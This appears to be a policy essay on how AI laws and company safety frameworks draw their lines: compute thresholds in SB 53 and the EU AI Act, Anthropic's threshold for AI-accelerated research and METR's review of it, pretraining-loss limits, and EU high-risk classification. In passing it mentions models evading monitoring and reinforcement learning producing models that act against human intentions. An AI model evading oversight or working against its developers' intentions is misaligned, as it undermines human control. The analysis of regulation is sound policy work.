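The 2023 order didn't say whether the later stages counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe how a developer could have exploited this gap. If it pretrained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned it with another 4 × 10²⁵, the total would be above the threshold even though each stage was below it. They suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because performance rises by about 2% at roughly that point.

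SB 53 more simply adds the computation for the original training run to that for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so this model would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU also uses a cumulative total, which includes the computation for generating synthetic training data. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after its release.

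SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model therefore does not qualify. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

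| Main duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What triggers or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | An incident involving a frontier model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Covers the company's frontier models |
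| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Covers certain employees |

Even the duties that seem to apply to the company as a whole therefore depend on the model. A large developer must have a safety framework, but the statute doesn't require the framework to cover the developer's smaller models. The EU likewise requires evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for each model with systemic risk.

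### Anthropic's models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that is cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). It is therefore roughly the measure that SB 53 uses.

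Those models aren't frontier models under SB 53, so the statute doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one. The duty to report critical safety incidents also doesn't apply if one of these models causes a serious incident. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily and can stop doing so.

Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and a commenter on LessWrong guesses that the company's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. One such model would be enough for SB 53 to apply to Anthropic. The company would then have to report on that model and protect whistleblowers, but the law wouldn't cover its more efficient models. If no model had exceeded the threshold and none in training was meant to, SB 53 wouldn't apply to Anthropic, whatever its revenue.

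McCandlish says in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that relying only on the threshold has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

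The claim of superior efficiency is good advertising, and outsiders can't compare it with other companies' figures, which are secret. But a company trying to escape regulation probably wouldn't announce that its models were below the threshold and ask legislators to lower it, so the legal boundary seems to have drifted without evasion.

The disclosure also weakens one argument for counting operations, which is that the number is easy to calculate. It is easy for the developer, but outsiders have often overestimated it for Claude. The LessWrong commenter first estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for an earlier Claude series, then used a figure about a quarter of that after Anthropic's statement. A regulator therefore needs access to the company's records to know which models the law covers.

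### How the line drifts when nobody evades it

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many AI tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years. Their estimate is that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability |
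|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The computation needed to train a model with this capability falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. After three years it is about 5 × 10²³ operations, one two-hundredth of the original amount. Developers want cheaper training anyway, so this happens without anyone splitting a training run or hiding a calculation.

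The table assumes that the rate stays constant and that the particular capability improves at the average rate. Neither is certain. The estimate comes from test results, so it probably reflects better training data and learning from stronger models as well as better algorithms.

Some methods work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who uses each improvement to shrink the next run may therefore gain less from it than the average suggests. McCandlish, however, expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research.

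Even if efficiency only triples each year, the same capability would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, which is still below both thresholds.

Whether this is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to watch the newest models, they needn't worry when an old capability falls out of the category. But the state laws are concerned with catastrophic risk, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A model that could help someone build a weapon is no safer for being cheaper to train, and it may be more dangerous because more people can afford one, though defenders will also have had time to prepare.

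The May 2024 version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This clause would have brought in efficient models that reached that performance with less compute. After developers and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which could only reduce the number of models covered. The governor vetoed the bill.

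### Lowering the count by design

Developers can also choose designs that need less training compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A capability that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch might then take 3 × 10²⁵.

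Suppose a company trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, keeps it for internal use and releases only a student model distilled from it. Under SB 53, the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, but the student isn't a frontier model unless it also exceeds the threshold. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may have no duties under SB 53.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models. The amendments of March 2026 removed them, along with a $100 million cost floor, and adopted California's wording. A common definition spares developers from having to classify the same model differently in each state, but it also leaves the same gap in every state that uses it. In New York, a distilled model could lose its coverage because the legislature changed the definition, even if the model itself stayed the same.

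Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model. At the top of that range, a regulator would treat a student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations as if it had used 2 × 10²⁶. This would close much of the gap, but it would also cover students that had learned very little from their teachers. The regulator would also have to know where each model came from, which is harder to establish than the size of one training run.

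In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A saving of 40% would reduce a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to 9 × 10²⁵.

A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer, for example by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. The trade-off extends further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

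If a normal answer costs one cent, using a hundred to a thousand times as much compute raises the cost to between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users but trivial for someone who needs one answer about how to attack a power grid, so the cost gives little protection in the cases that worry legislators most. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking the compute used to answer into account, but this would sacrifice one of the main advantages of a training threshold, because a developer can't know before release how much its customers will spend on an answer.

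All these techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Distilled models cost less to run than the models they learn from, and longer reasoning gives better answers. One company may use distillation to avoid a rule and another for ordinary engineering reasons, but the training-compute count is the same in both cases.

Developers also have fairly little incentive to evade the threshold for now. A patent applicant who meets the legal test gains an exclusive right, while a developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations mostly avoids some reporting. Few companies would accept a worse model to avoid those reports. The theory of strategic classification predicts that heavier duties would make a small redesign to stay under the threshold more worthwhile.

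### The opposite error

While efficient models drop below the threshold, ordinary growth in spending pushes others above it. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators intended the category for only a handful of models. About 20 models already met the EU's lower threshold at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

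These projections could be too low or too high. Epoch AI warns that they probably miss some models once a threshold is far below the compute used to train frontier models, because smaller models attract less attention and their developers publish less about them. But if outsiders have overestimated the compute in other companies' training runs, as they did with Anthropic's, fewer models will exceed the threshold than projected.

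The two errors can occur together. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model while another reaches the frontier with 8 × 10²⁵. The law covers only the mediocre model, and no compute threshold could cover the second model without also covering the first. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the mediocre model would leave out more of the efficient ones, while lowering it enough to include the second model would bring in many harmless ones.

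Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this cost because it does not require developers with little revenue to publish a safety framework. A company with ten models above the threshold can also reuse much of its paperwork. Compliance would cost much more if every model needed an independent audit.

### Compute as a first filter

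Defenders of these thresholds treat them as a rough measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute to detect potentially risky models, which developers would then have to report and examine more closely. Evaluations and risk assessments would help determine what precautions a model needs. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

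This answers much of the complaint about over-inclusion. A regulator can exempt a harmless model after a second look, but may never examine a dangerous one that fell below the threshold.

A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and a quick way to remove models that don't belong. The EU's design fits this fairly well, since it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, lets developers contest the presumption and allows the Commission to add models that the filter missed. The state definitions fit poorly because their threshold is ten times higher and compute alone decides whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model.

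### Changing the number

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves by a factor of about 1.6 in those three months, so the Commission would always be somewhat behind. Regular updates could still keep the error within a reasonable range.

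Each year, a California state department reviews whether the definitions still fit the technology and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can change the definitions. If the legislature passes a new statute two years after evidence that they no longer fit, the compute threshold will be off by a factor of 36.

Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover many of the models that SB 53 now misses. But at the same sixfold annual rate, a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress. Legislators who adopt it would need to start planning the next reduction immediately, and each reduction would cover more harmless models.

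California's $500 million revenue test spares small developers the heaviest duties, and better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue. But the test applies on top of the compute threshold, so it can't cover a rich company's model if efficient training keeps the model below that threshold.

### Regulating the company instead

Legislators could instead impose the duties on companies and have them cover all of a company's significant models. Whether a company is covered might depend on its yearly spending on AI research or its total compute across all training runs and experiments. Suppose a developer trains three models using 2 × 10²⁶, 8 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53's reporting duties cover only the first, while a company-based rule would cover all three, even if one was distilled from a larger model.

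Such a rule should also drift more slowly. When training becomes cheaper, a large developer usually spends the savings on more experiments or more models, so its total spending may not fall. The company also couldn't leave the category by redesigning one model. It might try to escape the rule by splitting into smaller firms, but legislators can count affiliates together, as California does for revenue.

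Even under existing law, it is still undecided which companies should be covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats who should be subject to rules like SB 53 as one of California's main design decisions. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that go further, calling for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

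Applying standards to every AI company would avoid the gap between large and small models, but someone would have to define "AI company." A bank that trains a fraud detector might qualify. If the definition is broad, the duties probably have to be light enough for small firms to meet. A narrow definition based on spending avoids that problem but misses newcomers.

New firms may become the hardest to regulate. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. Three years later, 5 × 10²³ operations may be enough to match that model, which would cost about $500,000 at the same price per operation. A firm with a few employees and no revenue could afford that, and neither the compute threshold nor a rule aimed at large companies would cover it. A threshold low enough to cover its model would also cover many ordinary ones, so the regulator would still have to find out what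 each model could do.

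## Thresholds defined by what a model can do

A law can also define its category by the ability that causes concern. The city council, for example, could license any planner that sends vans down residential streets. Adopting a better algorithm then wouldn't take a planner out of the category, but somebody would have to test each planner and decide how many vans it can send before it needs a license.

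President Biden's 2023 executive order included a capability-based definition as well as a compute threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the definition covered a model that exhibited, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. Adding safeguards didn't take a model outside the definition. But companies would have had to work out what "high" and "easily" meant, and the order's reporting duties used the compute threshold instead.

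### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU's AI Act combines a capability threshold with a compute threshold. A general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it has these capabilities.

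The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including benchmark results, the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The number of users doesn't measure what a model can do, so the Commission might designate a fairly ordinary model because millions of people rely on it.

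A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission. The developer can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission decides. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The phrase "most advanced" means that the threshold rises as the best models improve. Suppose the best models score 150 on some index of ability this year and 168 next year. A model that scores 150 has high-impact capabilities now but arguably won't next year, even though it will still be able to do everything it can do now. The Act also doesn't specify how close to the top a model has to be.

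The clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047 would have drifted in the other direction, covering more and more models over time, because it compared every model with one from 2024. A fixed standard like this suits legislators worried about a particular danger, such as help with a weapon, which doesn't go away when better models appear. Regulators who want to watch the newest models for dangers nobody has identified yet would do better with a moving standard like the EU's.

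### What a test can miss

The argument for testing capability is that capability is the real concern. A capability threshold would cover efficient models, like the Claude models that fell below California's compute threshold, and small models that had learned from larger ones, if they were capable enough. It could exempt a company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model.

However, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once every serious model scores above 95%, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and the authority needs a harder one. It then has to decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old limit, and it could change the threshold substantially without anyone noticing.

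The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes one attempt will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, somebody who makes a hundred has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of at least one success. That matters only if the user can recognise the success, but in hacking, for example, it is usually obvious whether an attack worked. A company that would prefer a low score doesn't have to cheat, because it can simply stop testing early.

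Somebody must also judge what the results mean. In November 2026, Anthropic and an outside evaluator had to decide whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Several AI companies have safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take when their models reach certain levels of ability. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them set the thresholds.

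Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", because a company whose models help build their successors might soon have systems that nobody has had time to understand. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

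1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report in which it said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

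METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

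The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody could measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the wording gave readers the false impression that the company was safely below the threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October, investigating the acceleration. It interviewed roughly 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't try the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

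Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimate varied a great deal with the method, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
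| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

Most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic employees also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. How much faster they work is a different question, because ten quick experiments can still produce nothing useful.

### Was the threshold crossed?

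Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the threshold's wording leaves at least three ways to dispute it.

METR measured well-specified tasks, but the threshold concerns "overall" capabilities. Tasks with clear answers are the easiest to train on and grade, so models may improve faster on them than in general.

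The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, with one sustained stretch at 13, and now rises by 20 a year. Progress has doubled relative to the average, but has risen by a factor of only about 1.5 relative to the fastest sustained rate, which is the baseline the threshold specifies. Brinsa reports that Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

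The second condition requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and estimated, very tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This is probably enough, but it wouldn't be if the policy required AI alone to double the pace. If progress went from 10 points a year to 20, AI contributed 8 of the extra 10 points. The pace without AI would have been 12, so AI raised it by a factor of about 1.7.

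In the first filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The words "or expects" in the first condition made this possible. They are useful in a warning, which should come before the danger. They also let the company accept METR's practical conclusion without conceding that its current models had met the threshold in August or since.

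### Who decides

A developer that follows its own framework writes the test and applies it, as Anthropic did when it wrote the threshold, held the evidence and announced the result. In patent law, the applicant writes the claim, but an official applies a test that somebody else wrote.

Outside review has reduced this problem but not removed it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from February and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

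The terms were better for the November assessment, since METR had sole control of its conclusions and the right to disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

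Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would make the evidence easier to check, but the company would still write the thresholds.

A company can also rewrite its thresholds. The August report defined them in more detail than before. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that such thresholds should be taken "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company would probably act as though the model had crossed it.

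Mowshowitz thinks this flexibility has mostly led to sensible decisions so far. But a threshold is meant to commit a company before it has a valuable product waiting for release. If the company can redefine the category once the product is ready, outsiders are relying on its good sense, as they would without a threshold.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic's biology thresholds depend heavily on the word "novel." The lower one concerns help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one concerns help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one.

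There are sensible reasons for the distinction. Governments can prepare vaccines, treatments and detectors for a known agent, but not for one nobody has seen. Creating a new agent also presumably takes more expertise than copying an old one, so a model that can help with it is probably more capable.

The word "novel" is hard to apply in borderline cases. If a model helps someone slightly modify a known agent, or produce an unmodified one by a new method, the result could reasonably be classed as novel or not. Patent examiners face a similar question whenever an applicant changes one element of an old invention, and their rule is to compare the claim with everything the public already knows. Weapons evaluators can't easily do the same, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Novelty is also only a proxy for harm, since a known agent that spreads easily could kill far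 more people than a new one that doesn't.

According to Mowshowitz, the August report narrowed the higher threshold so that it covers only models that "substitute for the scarce human expertise" such work requires. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about excluding the others. A model might increase the danger without replacing a scientist, for example by helping existing experts work faster. Whether such a model meets the threshold would depend on how the company interprets "substitute".

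### A common limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on such words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is

loss = −ln *p*

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Researchers also express this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Here it is 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

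*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using this measure in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. The matter seemed urgent because OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to calculations in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

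Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the arithmetic, the compute count falls but the loss doesn't change. Loss has also remained informative for years, while benchmarks have stopped being useful.

Pachocki acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, made the second point with figures. A Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

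| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress in 2026, so that 12-point gap is about eight months of progress.

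Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a company trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its measured loss is infinite if the test contains a Z. The model would comply with any limit but could still be extremely capable.

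An auditor would spot that trick immediately. Other cases are less clear. A company might have good engineering reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text into tokens, but either change could make the measured loss worse. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to bring out hidden abilities. They concede that it may still be unclear what counts as gaming, and Pachocki didn't name anyone to decide.

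The third objection is that a limit would shift effort elsewhere. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods during the pause and use them all at once when it ended.

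Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and that companies could amend it. This is persuasive if the limit is one of several, but a limit used alone would reward a company for building the next o3 instead of the next GPT-4.5.

Kaplan would add three measures that cover what loss misses: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But METR had just estimated the third at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method.

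### Capabilities research and other research

Instead of limiting what a model can do, companies could limit the resources they spend on making it more capable. Under a proposal by Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company would have to classify all the computing it does. The most important line runs through its research:

- Capabilities compute has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these.
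- Non-capabilities research has minimal side effects on capabilities.

Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. For example, a project with a very small positive effect belongs in both categories, in the first because it has "any" effect and in the second because the effect is "minimal".

Suppose a team builds a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning so that people can supervise the model. Another team could use the same tool to train a model that reasons better. If "any positive effect" includes that possibility, most safety research would count as capabilities research, because understanding a model usually helps people improve it. If it doesn't, a company short of capabilities compute has a reason to redescribe the project as supervision and leave the training use out of the paperwork, even though the code and the computing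 would stay the same.

Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little, provided that a company can't use the non-capabilities share in a way that greatly improves its models. This gives whoever sorts the projects a purpose to guide them, which European patent examiners largely lack when they decide what is "technical". But a research project's effect on future models is often unknown when it runs. An auditor who classifies the reasoning tool in November would have to guess whether anyone will train a model with it in March.

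## Rules defined by use: the EU's high-risk list and New York City's hiring law

Unlike a research project, a finished product usually comes with a statement of its purpose, and the EU's AI Act relies on such statements to classify AI systems. A program that measures how closely two documents match carries almost no legal duties if a library buys it to find similar books, but many if an employer buys it to compare job applicants.

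### The purpose the provider states

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, policing and border control. Under employment, the annex lists tools for recruiting, promoting or dismissing people, and for assigning them tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Software that assigns delivery rounds to van drivers by distance isn't on the list, but software that gives the longest rounds to the drivers who worked fastest last month probably is.

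The provider, normally the company that develops the system, states the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A US patent examiner can disregard a phrase such as "for grocery deliveries", but under the AI Act such a phrase can determine whether the main duties apply.

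Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Since human oversight is one of the duties, a provider can't take a system out of the category just by adding a person who approves each result.

Whether a component counts as a safety component under the Act depends on the effects of its failure as well as its stated purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a component that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a lift's door control by calling it a comfort feature. Annex III has no general safeguard of this kind.

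The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules nine days before most were due to start. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

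Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and describe every later update as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

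### One CV screener, four descriptions

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads 200 applications for a job, compares each with the job description, scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top 20. This use is clearly on the high-risk list. But Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions, on the reasoning that such a system doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider makes this assessment itself, so the company's lawyer could argue for each of the four conditions without changing the software.

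The first condition covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The lawyer writes that the tool "sorts applications into folders", which are called "strong match", "possible match" and "weak match". The European Commission accepts tools that convert files, detect duplicates or sort documents into fixed categories, such as school applications by grade. It doesn't accept tools that score, rank or label material as more or less useful, so a tool that puts applications in a "weak match" folder doesn't meet the condition.

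A provider can also exempt a system that improves the result of completed human work. The lawyer therefore has the recruiter skim the applications and pick 20 names, then describes the tool as refining that selection. Under the draft guidelines, an improvement may not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. A tool that replaces one applicant with another changes the prospects of both, so it would not qualify. A program that flagged contradictions in the recruiter's finished notes would.

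For the third exemption, the lawyer describes a pattern check that "compares the recruiter's choices with earlier hiring decisions and points out departures". This exemption lets a system play a larger role, because a reviewer may change the original decision after seeing the comparison. But the recruiter must have finished assessing the applicants first, and a person must properly review the tool's findings. The tool also may not infer criteria from past decisions and propose a new result. A message that recruiters usually interview people like applicant 47 comes very close to this. A tool that looks for bias in last year's anonymised hiring records would qualify for the exemption.

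That leaves preparatory tasks. The lawyer writes that the tool "prepares a briefing for the recruiter, who makes every decision". The Commission would count a briefing as preparatory if it gave general information, such as the legal rules for the post, or put everyone's degrees into standard categories. It doesn't count a recommendation about a particular applicant as preparatory, even when the recruiter is free to ignore it.

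In all four cases, the lawyer can still argue about how much the tool influences the recruiter. But that argument doesn't help if the tool profiles people, because under the Act a listed system that does so is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The screener uses personal data from a CV to predict how well somebody would do a job, which is profiling under any of the four descriptions, so the tool is high-risk. To dispute this, the lawyer would have to deny that the score evaluates anyone, which would contradict the sales team's claim to employers that the tool finds the best candidates.

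The profiling rule also applies to people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from past hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That evaluation counts as profiling, so the system loses the third exemption, which it could otherwise have used.

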